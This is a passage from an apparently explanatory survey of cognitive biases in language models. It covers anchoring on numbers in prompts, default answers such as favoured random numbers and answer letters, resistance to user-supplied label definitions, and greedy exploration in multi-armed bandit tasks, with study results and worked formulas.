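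Strong models still shift on questions they can't answer from memory. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes estimation questions in which a donation depended on whether the answer fell above or below a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning set to high, usually gave much higher answers when the threshold was at the 80th percentile than when it was at the 20th. Some of that shift is defensible, because a threshold in a bet might be a reasonable hint about the answer.

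Anchoring is harder to justify on these grounds in the error-counting experiment. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closely followed the count stated in the prompt, even when it was wrong, although they could have checked it against the passage. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores can have a similar influence on models that grade other work.

### Does thinking longer help?

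*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more reasoning weakens anchoring in models, as it should if anchoring is a hasty first impression. The test covered seven models from four families and used five anchoring problems and 25 problems on other biases, all from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). In the control version, the model makes an estimate on a percentage scale with 11 options. In the anchored version, it must first compare the quantity with a given number.

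Kraishan gave each version to each model ten times and divided the average shift by the length of the scale. Every model's answers moved towards the anchors. The average was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on the 11-option scale, and individual models ranged from 0.11 to 0.20.

Kraishan then requested different limits on reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. The limits had little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens under the lowest positive limit and only 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model frequently exceeded the limits. Within the ranges the models produced, anchoring did not reliably decline with more reasoning. The result rests on only five anchoring problems, and it doesn't cover very long deliberation, because no model averaged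 more than about 3,400 tokens in any condition.

This seems to conflict with SynAnchors, where reasoning models did better. The type of question probably explains some of the difference. Reasoning may help a model recall or calculate a fact, but a management scenario gives it nothing to check the anchor against. That can't explain all of the difference, because Takenami and colleagues also saw an improvement in negotiations, which have no correct answer to recall.

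A simpler remedy is to have the model restate every number in the prompt before answering. In Kraishan's experiment, this reduced anchoring on all five problems. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and with so few problems it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). In DeepSeek-V3, restating the numbers increased anchoring.

Jhang asked models for five estimates instead of one, with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. The method has a precedent in people, since averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. The irrelevant-anchor index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

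Asking for five estimates can help a weak model and harm a better one. One possible explanation, which the data don't test, is that the request makes a model vary its answers. This would lead a model that otherwise repeats the anchor to list other values, but it would also make a model that already has the right answer add wrong ones, and the anchor is an obvious candidate.

Changing the answer scale has a similar drawback, since it can make answers less sensitive to anchors but also less accurate. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's five-estimate answers shifted by 3.3 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 but by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 13. However, in Jhang's larger preregistered test of four other models on probability problems, scales ending at 13 or 15 increased the average error by 7 to 12 points.

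### Why results depend on the method

Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the experiment, which gave widely conflicting results, differed in model family, standing instructions, the distance between anchors, how the anchor reached the model, question topic, and the treatment of outliers. A researcher could choose three models from different families, report that all three show human-like anchoring, and appear to have checked robustness thoroughly. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and readers rarely learn about the versions that didn't work.

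Vaccaro therefore recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, as Jhang did for the main experiments. The few formal tests of irrelevant anchors that passed Jhang's screening, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, found no significant effect in the ordinary single-answer format. These results are useful to weigh against studies that report only a striking positive result, though they don't prove the effect is absent.

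The number of answer options can determine whether a model appears to be anchored. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) converted estimation questions into multiple choice and varied the number of options. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved down after a low anchor and up after a high one on 66% of the questions. With two options, the same model's answers did so on only 2%, and on average they moved away from both anchors.

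The scores also can't be compared directly because they are calculated differently. Kraishan divides the shift in the model's answer by the length of the answer scale, while the 0.36 from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune comes from dividing by the distance between two anchors. Kraishan's lower score of 0.163 therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect. If the anchor lay 30 percentage points from the model's original answer, a shift of 16 points would move the answer more than halfway to the anchor.

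### Confidence protects right and wrong answers

Knowledge seems to protect a model against anchors, but a model can be confident without being right. Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated knowledge from confidence in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies. One question is how old Gandhi was when he died, and its anchored prompts begin with a statement that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79. For each question, the researchers fixed nine possible answers and calculated the probability each model assigned to them.

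The model's certainty was the probability of its most probable answer when the prompt had no anchor. Its error was the distance between its average answer and the truth. To measure the anchor's effect, Owusu and Feldman added up the absolute changes in the nine probabilities and halved the total, which gives the share of probability that moved from some answers to others. For example, if the probabilities of three answers go from 70, 20 and 10% to 50, 20 and 30%, the share is 20%.

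Models shifted less when they were more certain. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the share that moved. Once certainty was controlled for, the accuracy of the original answer made no significant difference, so the slot machine's number shifted confident wrong answers about as much as confident right ones. The main findings also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

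Simple arithmetic may partly explain why confident answers resist anchors more. Suppose an anchor divides the odds of the model's favourite answer by three. An answer at 50% falls to 25%, but one at 95% falls only to about 86%. Bayes' rule also shifts confident beliefs less, whether or not they are true, since the reasoner doesn't know that yet. We would therefore expect even a well-behaved system to resist more when it is more confident, although a number from a slot machine shouldn't shift its estimate at all.

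Owusu and Feldman also report that training after the initial text-prediction stage strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. This holds when they pool the models, but results for individual models are less consistent. The table gives the change in the share of probability that moved for each standard deviation of certainty. The distilled models learned from the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

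| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | −0.055 | −0.023 |
| Instruction-tuned | −0.053 | −0.084 |
| Distilled | −0.066 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen and left it almost unchanged in Llama. The distilled Qwen model had the weakest link, but it comes from a version specialised in mathematics, so distillation may not be the cause. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the untuned models differ in how they scale their confidence, so pooling them would hide the link. Their claim is narrower than saying that post-training generally makes confidence more protective.

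High anchors moved more probability than low ones, but this measure counts movement in any direction. In instruction-tuned models, low anchors lowered the average answer on only 50 to 64% of questions, so they evidently affected the models' answers but often didn't move them towards the anchor.

### Attributing probabilities to the anchor

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how much the anchor in the prompt contributed to the probability of each answer in six small and now old models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Each prompt had four fields: a scene such as a spinning wheel, a question asking whether a quantity was above or below the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The anchor appeared in both the scene and the comparison question.

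Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability a model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. The shift in the model's estimate is the difference between its averages under a high and a low anchor. In the standard version, with anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was 7.2 percentage points. Dividing this by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 for people on the original African countries question. Valencia-Clavijo left that question out of the totals because the models could have read about the experiment during training.

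The attribution step uses the *Banzhaf value*, a measure from the theory of voting power. For a possible answer, such as 45%, the step compares the logarithm of the answer's probability with and without the anchor in the prompt. If removing the anchor lowers the logarithm from −4.0 to −4.7, the anchor had roughly doubled the probability, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. The effect may depend on what else the prompt contains, so the step repeats the comparison for all eight combinations of the other three fields, from all present to all absent. The average of the eight differences is the anchor's Banzhaf value for that answer. Four fields give only 16 prompts to score, so the value can be computed exactly.

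Valencia-Clavijo then averaged these values over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. The results often did not match the models' behaviour. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after a high anchor, but the high anchor's average contribution was often smaller than the low anchor's.

A high anchor can have a larger average contribution than a low anchor without changing the estimate. This would happen if it made every answer from 0% to 100% twice as probable as the low anchor did, because the answers' relative probabilities would stay the same. The estimate changes only when the anchor favours some answers over others, and averaging over all the answers discards that information. The values for individual answers could be more revealing. Some of the 16 prompts are also very odd, because removing the anchor leaves a question about whether the percentage is larger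 or smaller with no number to compare it to. The method also treats the model as a closed box and, as Valencia-Clavijo says, doesn't identify any internal mechanism.

### Locating the pathways inside the model

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman examined the internals of four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 estimation questions. The model chooses among nine lettered options. In one example, the correct answer is 27 days and the prompt includes a slot machine that shows either 15 or 49. Each anchored prompt has a control of the same length, with a string of Xs in place of the number.

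They needed a single quantity to trace, and chose the score of the correct option minus the score of the option that matches the anchor:

$$m = \text{score}(\text{correct}) - \text{score}(\text{anchor}).$$

These are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A smaller $m$ means the anchor has become a stronger competitor, and $m$ fell on average in all four models under both anchors.

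A model of this kind contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. The most direct way to find the parts that matter is to run the model on one prompt, replace the activity of one component with its activity on the other prompt, and see how $m$ changes. But that takes a separate run for each component, and there are far more connections than components. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once:

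1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the anchored prompt, and record the internal activity in both cases.
2. For each component or connection, calculate the difference in activity between the two runs.
3. Calculate the gradient of $m$, which states how much $m$ would change if that activity changed slightly.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient. A large result means that the anchor changed the activity there and that the change matters for the answer.
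5. Rank the connections and keep the highest-ranked ones as a candidate circuit.

The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so the best version of the method averages it over several points between the two prompts.

To check a circuit, the researchers ran the control prompt but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from the anchored run. Suppose $m$ is 4 on the control prompt and 1 on the anchored prompt, and keeping only the circuit at its control values gives 3.4. The circuit has recovered $(3.4-1)/(4-1)$, or 80%, of the difference. Averaged over different sizes, circuits built from the best ranking of connections recovered 92 to 97%, while those built from rankings of whole components recovered at most about 71%. The effect therefore seems to depend more on particular routes through the model than on a few biased components.

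Low and high anchors largely share these routes. In each model, about two thirds of the connections in the top 5% were the same for both, and a circuit found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. The routes were concentrated in the middle and later layers in the Qwen family and in earlier layers in the Llama family. Huang and colleagues had found anchoring effects in relatively shallow layers, which fits Llama better than Qwen.

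Instruction tuning preserved the approximate location but changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the difference. Choosing the top 5% by the instruction-tuned version's ranking instead recovered 29%. A repair that targeted these connections might therefore stop working after further training.

The circuits explain how the model chooses between two answer options, which isn't quite the same as anchoring. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changes in $m$ correlated only weakly (0.18) with shifts in the average estimate after high anchors. The pathways may also carry any number from the prompt towards the answer, including numbers the model should use. Repeating the procedure with a reliable source instead of the slot machine would help settle this. If the pathways were the same, blocking them would make the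 model worse at using good information.

### How far the likeness to people goes

Models' outputs resemble human anchoring in several ways. Estimates usually move towards the number in the prompt, they move less when the answer is well known, and an instruction to ignore the number doesn't reliably help. Owusu and Feldman point out that people are also more susceptible to anchoring when they are less confident.

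Of the six biases in Kraishan's study, only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people. The framing effect, for example, changes people's preferences when the same options are presented as gains instead of losses, but all seven models leaned in the opposite direction. So anchoring can't simply be part of a general tendency to imitate human misjudgement.

There is little evidence that the causes are the same in models and people either. Owusu and Feldman suggest a parallel with the resource-rational theory, in which people stop adjusting when more thought isn't worth the effort. But their models scored fixed answers without any written reasoning, so they couldn't decide how long to think. Kraishan's models could, but thinking longer did not reliably move their estimates further from the anchor, as the theory predicts it should. The selective accessibility theory is no easier to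 confirm, because a map of the connections that carry an anchor's influence doesn't show whether they carry remembered facts that fit the number or only the number itself.

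## Answers a model gives by default

A default is an answer that a model habitually favours. Unlike an anchor, it doesn't have to be in the prompt to affect an estimate. To detect default bias, researchers change something that should matter, or ask for varied answers, and check whether the answer stays the same. They detect anchoring by checking whether the answer moves when they change a number that shouldn't matter.

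Models give default answers in practical work, for instance when they keep proposing the same parameters for GPU code or conventional settings for training a network. These defaults are easier to measure in simpler tasks where the right pattern of answers is known.

### Random numbers with favourites

If someone repeatedly asks for a random number from 1 to 100, each number should come up about 1% of the time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 times and got 42 in 78% of the answers. When the range was 1 to 10, 97% of the answers were 7. When the model was told not to pick 42, the most common answer became 37, at 52%. The most common answers from models in five other families were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

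*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found similar clusters in newer models, including ones that reason before answering. One summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes running an internal random-number generator, which the model doesn't have, and getting 3, but the model then answered 8.

The favourite can also depend on an option's position in the list. When asked to choose at random from left, right, up, down and fire, models tended to pick "up". When the list began with up and down instead, they tended to pick "left" and "right", which had moved to the middle.

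Gu and colleagues show how such a habit could do harm with an agent that guards four servers. The agent inspects one server per request, and the prompt tells it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker can't exploit a pattern. If $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ receives, an attacker who has watched the agent will pick the least inspected server and succeed with probability

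$$1 - \min_i p_i.$$

Inspecting the servers equally limits this rate to 75%. Against three recent Gemini models, the rate was between 96.6% and 99.9%, so the models gave the neglected server at most 3.4% of their inspections.

The models could nevertheless use a random number they were given to make a random choice. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can multiply 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, drop the fraction, and count four places on from the first colour. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test for equal frequencies, and those with at least 8 billion could also convert the number into a draw from a bell curve. Their choices were biased again when they had to choose the starting number themselves.

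Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* reports better results when a model writes a random string and then calculates its answer from it. This may be because a long string varies in many places, which the calculation can combine, whereas a single starting number can itself be one the model picks by default.

Past answers in the context helped too. When Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick numbers from 0 to 9 with all its previous picks listed, it chose each number fairly equally often, although it tended to avoid recent ones. With only the last pick listed, it mostly jumped between 7 and the low numbers 1 and 2. So a record in the context can correct a default without changing the weights. But here the prompt gave the right distribution, and the model had no outcomes to interpret.

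### How concentrated is a default?

The share of the favourite answer roughly measures concentration, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. Gu and colleagues provide enough detail for a better measure. They turned off the reasoning of OLMo3-7B-Think, a small open model, asked it for a random digit, and recorded the probability of each digit. They also recorded these probabilities for the base model, the version trained only to predict text. The figures are percentages.

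| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| After post-training | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The probability that two separate requests produce the same digit is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the post-trained model,

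$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.694^2 + 0.155^2 + 0.083^2 + 0.044^2 + \dots \approx 0.51.$$

Dividing 1 by this sum gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely answers that would produce the same rate of repetition. For the post-trained model, it is 1/0.51, or about 1.9. The base model's sum is 0.107, which gives 9.3 out of a possible 10. Another measure is the total probability above 10% on the over-used digits, which would have to move to other digits to make all ten equally likely. This total is 65% after post-training and 11% before.

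### Preferred letters and positions

A model's default answer on a multiple-choice test can be a particular letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models, mostly open ones that are now several generations old. They moved every correct answer in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was A and 41.2% when every one was D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 74.2% for C to 60.9% for D. Llama-30B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo when every correct answer was A, though it trailed by 14 points on the original test.

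Since A normally comes first, this doesn't show whether a model prefers the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested one version with the letters shuffled, so that the first option might be labelled C, and another with no letters. They measured the bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Most of its bias was evidently towards letters, but some other models still had a marked preference for certain positions without them.

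The bias is smaller in more recent models but hasn't disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the MMLU test and calculated the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letter.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
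| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The large gap for Qwen3-1.7B after five examples may not come purely from a default, because the correct letters in the examples can also act as a cue. Models trained to reason at length showed almost no gap in English. Models did worse in other languages, and GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese when asked to think step by step.

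A gap in accuracy can understate a model's habit of choosing a default letter, because a model that knows the answer does not fall back on it. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models the options from Ukrainian judges' exams without the questions, so that they could not use such knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. Because A was correct more often than the other letters, the habit alone would have produced a score of 28.7%.

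To separate a preference for certain letters from knowledge of the law, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that always answers A scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, an average of 25%. Any other way of choosing letters without regard to content also averages 25%, so a higher score must come from the content of the options. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above 25%, so it was recognising plausible law without seeing the question.

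Models also prefer certain positions for the correct answer when they write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all of them underused D. Removing the letters pushed the correct answer towards the first position, so the letters reduce this bias. This differs from Zheng's tests of models answering questions, where the letters were the main source of bias.

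Asking again with the options in a different order is a simple remedy when a model favors one letter. *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system, chose D on 22 of 50 questions. When its developers noticed this, they asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on their development set from 85.4% to 90.2%. The gain came from only two changed answers, both corrections.

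### Labels that resist a new definition

Researchers and companies also use models to label text, and they often have their own meaning for a label. For example, one project may count a message as toxic only if it attacks someone's identity, while another counts anything that disrupts an online game. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested whether models adopt the user's meaning. They gave nine models 1,000 texts from each of five toxicity datasets, first with only the name of the label and then with definitions, examples or both.

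Supplying the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Casanova and colleagues also measured how often a fuller prompt led a model to the right label for texts it had first labelled wrongly. This *rescue rate* was 34.8%. It peaked at 51.8% when the model had stated a confidence of 60 to 70% in its first answer and fell to 20.8% when the stated confidence was above 90%, a pattern the researchers call *decision stickiness*.

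There were only two labels, so any change of answer would have corrected the error. But the 34.8% combines different kinds of prompt, including some with a definition borrowed from another dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the right definition. Some of the errors may also be arguable, since the correct label is whatever the dataset's human annotators chose, and single words from game chat such as "noob" can't be judged reliably without the surrounding conversation.

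Anchors also seemed to shift wrong answers less when the model was confident in them, which Bayes' rule partly justifies. That justification is weaker for a user's definition of toxicity, because the user is deciding what the word will mean in the task, not offering evidence for the model to weigh against what it already believes.

The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. Definitions that required an attack on someone's identity made them apply the label 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely, while the broadest definitions made them apply it 9 to 13 points too often. Average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91% throughout, so it did not reveal when a definition was wrong. These results are compatible with stickiness if a definition mainly changes a model's answers on borderline cases and not on cases where it is confident.

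In a further test, Casanova and colleagues tried to correct errors over three turns, adding examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider. At each turn, they showed the model its earlier answers and confidence. The rescue rate rose from 7.5% to 16.3% and then 18.7%, but reached only 8.5% for errors made with high confidence. The procedure was iterative but gave no real feedback, because they never told the model that its label was wrong.

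The same study offers a way to estimate this kind of domain prior before labelling begins. The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs).

Part of the resistance may come from the label's name. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examined a system that chooses between named options, such as "hold" and "escalate", that the user defines. An option's name interfered with the system's use of its definition, and removing the name from the model's input removed this effect. But without names, such a system can't use them as a guide when a definition is short or missing.

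A model that changes its label when given a new definition may be reacting to the wording rather than following the definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how labels change between competing definitions of a concept, such as protest, with how they change between paraphrases of the same definition.

### Different stories, different habits

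A model can have a default way of working as well as a default answer. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In every game the agent goes through four stages and can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. They ran three models through 1,890 sessions and gave them one of ten personalities, such as methodical or sociable.

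All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these actions as the personality did. Wang and colleagues call such tendencies *narrative priors* and attribute them to stereotypes in the training text, where doctors consult people and detectives examine evidence.

The habit was associated with success in one of the three games, the computer game, where sessions with more reading succeeded more often (a correlation of about 0.34). In two of the three models, more talking in the disease game and more testing in the mansion were associated with less success, with correlations as low as −0.29 and −0.25. These correlations are modest and don't prove that an agent would have done better by talking less. The games also differed slightly, with five to seven characters and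 12 to 15 documents. The software cleared the agent's context after each stage and kept only its last answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether experience would have changed the habit.

Personality descriptions had more consistent effects across stories when they named an action. For example, "Prefers learning through conversation" had a consistent effect, but a taste for high-level thinking did not. Removing the action words from one description reduced its consistency by 95%.

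### Where defaults come from

The simplest explanation is that the default answers are common in the training text. Gu and colleagues suggest this is why models favour 7 and 42. Frequency probably explains why a default is 42 and not 58, but it doesn't explain why the preference is so strong. The base OLMo3 model had learned from an enormous amount of text and still spread its probability almost evenly over the digits. Zheng and colleagues also found no consistent letter preference across Llama models of different sizes, although the models were trained on the same data.

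Post-training seems to cause much of the concentration on default answers. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-2 through its training and measured how much of its probability was misplaced on five sampling tasks. The misplaced share was 24% in the base model, 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preferences between answers, and 44% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Additional training does not always increase this share. It was 17% in a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional words and code fragments, slightly better than the base model's 20%, but 54% in the instruction-tuned version.

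Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because if raters give one answer an average score of 0.51 and another 0.50, a model maximises its expected score by always giving the first. But raters can't be the whole cause, since OLMo-2's answers became more concentrated before the preference stage, and Jang and colleagues found the same effect in a Mistral model whose published training involved no human ratings of this kind.

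Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can make a default look stronger. It often uses a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities are squared, so the share of the digit 3 in the OLMo3 example rises from 69% to 94% (0.481/0.514). At $T = 0$ the model always picks the most likely token. Many experiments, including Casanova's and Li's, use $T = 0$, so a slight lean in the probabilities can produce the same answer every time.

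Raising the temperature only partly undoes this. At $T = 2$, the digit 3 would still have a 40% share. Jang and colleagues found cases in which the favourite led the second option by 14 units on the logarithmic scale. A 70/30 split corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. Restoring that split would take a temperature of about 14/0.85, or 17, but the service they used allows at most 2.

Changing the model's weights works better. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then trained the model on groups of its own answers, rewarding outcomes that were too rare in the group and penalising those that were too common. After training, it gave heads a probability of 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

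### When a default is useful

Always giving the same answer can be the best policy for guessing random draws, but it is useless for simulating them. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. If the task had been to guess draws from an urn with the original proportions, always guessing A would have been right 70% of the time, while guessing A and B in those proportions would have been right 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

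Default answers matter to researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. When GPT-4o answered the same question 50 times as the same imaginary person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Asking once for the whole distribution of opinion roughly halved the error against real survey data.

Defaults are also useful when a request leaves something out. If nobody has defined an option called "escalate", the model has to assume a meaning, and reading the documentation first is a reasonable way to approach a computer fault. Keeping the default is an error once the user has defined the word differently or the evidence favours another approach.

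## Bandit tasks where option names mislead

Most of the models described so far received no feedback on whether their default answers were right. A *multi-armed bandit* is one of the simplest tasks that provides such feedback. The name comes from a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look the same but pay differently. In each round the player chooses one option, or *arm*, and sees only that arm's reward, so the player can learn about an arm only by choosing it.

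### Regret and the UCB1 rule

Researchers usually score a player by *regret*, the reward it missed by not choosing the best arm every time. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret after $T$ rounds as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \, T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best arm's average reward and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm the player chose in round $t$. If three arms have average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, each choice of the middle arm adds 25 to the regret and each choice of the worst arm adds 50.

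The textbook also sets out UCB1, a common benchmark algorithm based on the upper confidence bound described earlier. UCB1 tries each arm once, and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_t(a)}}.$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far, and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm is tried more often. In a task of 100 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is 0.68 after 20 tries and 0.39 after 60.

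Without the bonus the algorithm is *greedy*, and it can get stuck on a worse arm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives an example with two arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. If the algorithm tries each arm once, and the better arm gives 0 while the worse one gives 1, it never returns to the better arm, because an average of 0 is always lower than an average that includes a 1. If the arms give 1 in 60% and 40% of tries, this happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of cases. Starting with more samples or with a Bayesian prior doesn't rule out such failures.

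### Whether models explore at all

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models explore without special training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Of the dozens of prompt designs tested, only one worked, and only with GPT-4. It combined a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward so far, and a request to reason step by step. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. More rounds don't fix this, because a model that has stopped pressing the best button gets no new evidence that it is the best.

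In half of its ten runs, GPT-4 with the basic prompt never chose the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds. Over all 100 rounds, it still earned a higher median reward than the UCB algorithm (0.63 against 0.55 on a rescaled measure), so the problem could not be seen from the rewards alone.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit tasks with ten arms and 50 rounds. The versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 arms on average and then mostly stayed with the best one they had found. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to repeat the most frequent choice in its history, even if its rewards were low. Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, but still not enough.

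*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from interpreting it. One of four buttons turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without reward, then named the biased one. Longer reasoning cut the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models interpreted evidence as well as people did, but every model lost more than people through its choice of which buttons to press.

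Early commitment also occurs outside button tasks. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that could delegate work to either of two peers settled on one within the first few of 50 rounds, often the worse one. Redko and colleagues saw greedy search over numerical functions. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues report that frontier models tried to explore but stayed close to candidates already in their context.

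### The same task under different names

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave the arms names that would lead a model to expect a high reward, which button colours give it little reason to do. The main task had three arms, with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and ten rounds. The prompt listed each arm's name, how often the model had chosen it, and its average reward so far. In the main experiments, each arm gave the same reward every time, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

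Some names were random strings, such as f4tjo5, used as a control. Others were sentiment words ("excellent", "typical", "awful"), ranks ("Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward", "Lowest Reward") or domain terms that suited the story. In one story, a farmer chose between Productive Grassland, Rocky Hills and Arid Desert. In another, a clothing website chose between garments that did or didn't fit the customer's climate. A third setting was a plain bandit problem with no story. In the helpful version, the best arm, with a reward of 75, had the most promising name. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst arms.

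Austin and colleagues ran each condition ten times with two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They divided regret by its maximum of 500 (ten rounds at 50 points each), so always choosing the best arm scores 0 and always choosing the worst scores 1. Picking an arm at random and staying with it scores 0.5 on average. UCB1 scored 0.15, which is the normalized regret from trying each arm once and then choosing only the best, or (0 + 25 + 50)/500.

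The table gives normalised regret with helpful names first and misleading names second.

| Names and setting | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, plain bandit | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Ranks, clothing | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Domain terms, farm | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Domain terms, clothing | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
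| Sentiment words, clothing | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
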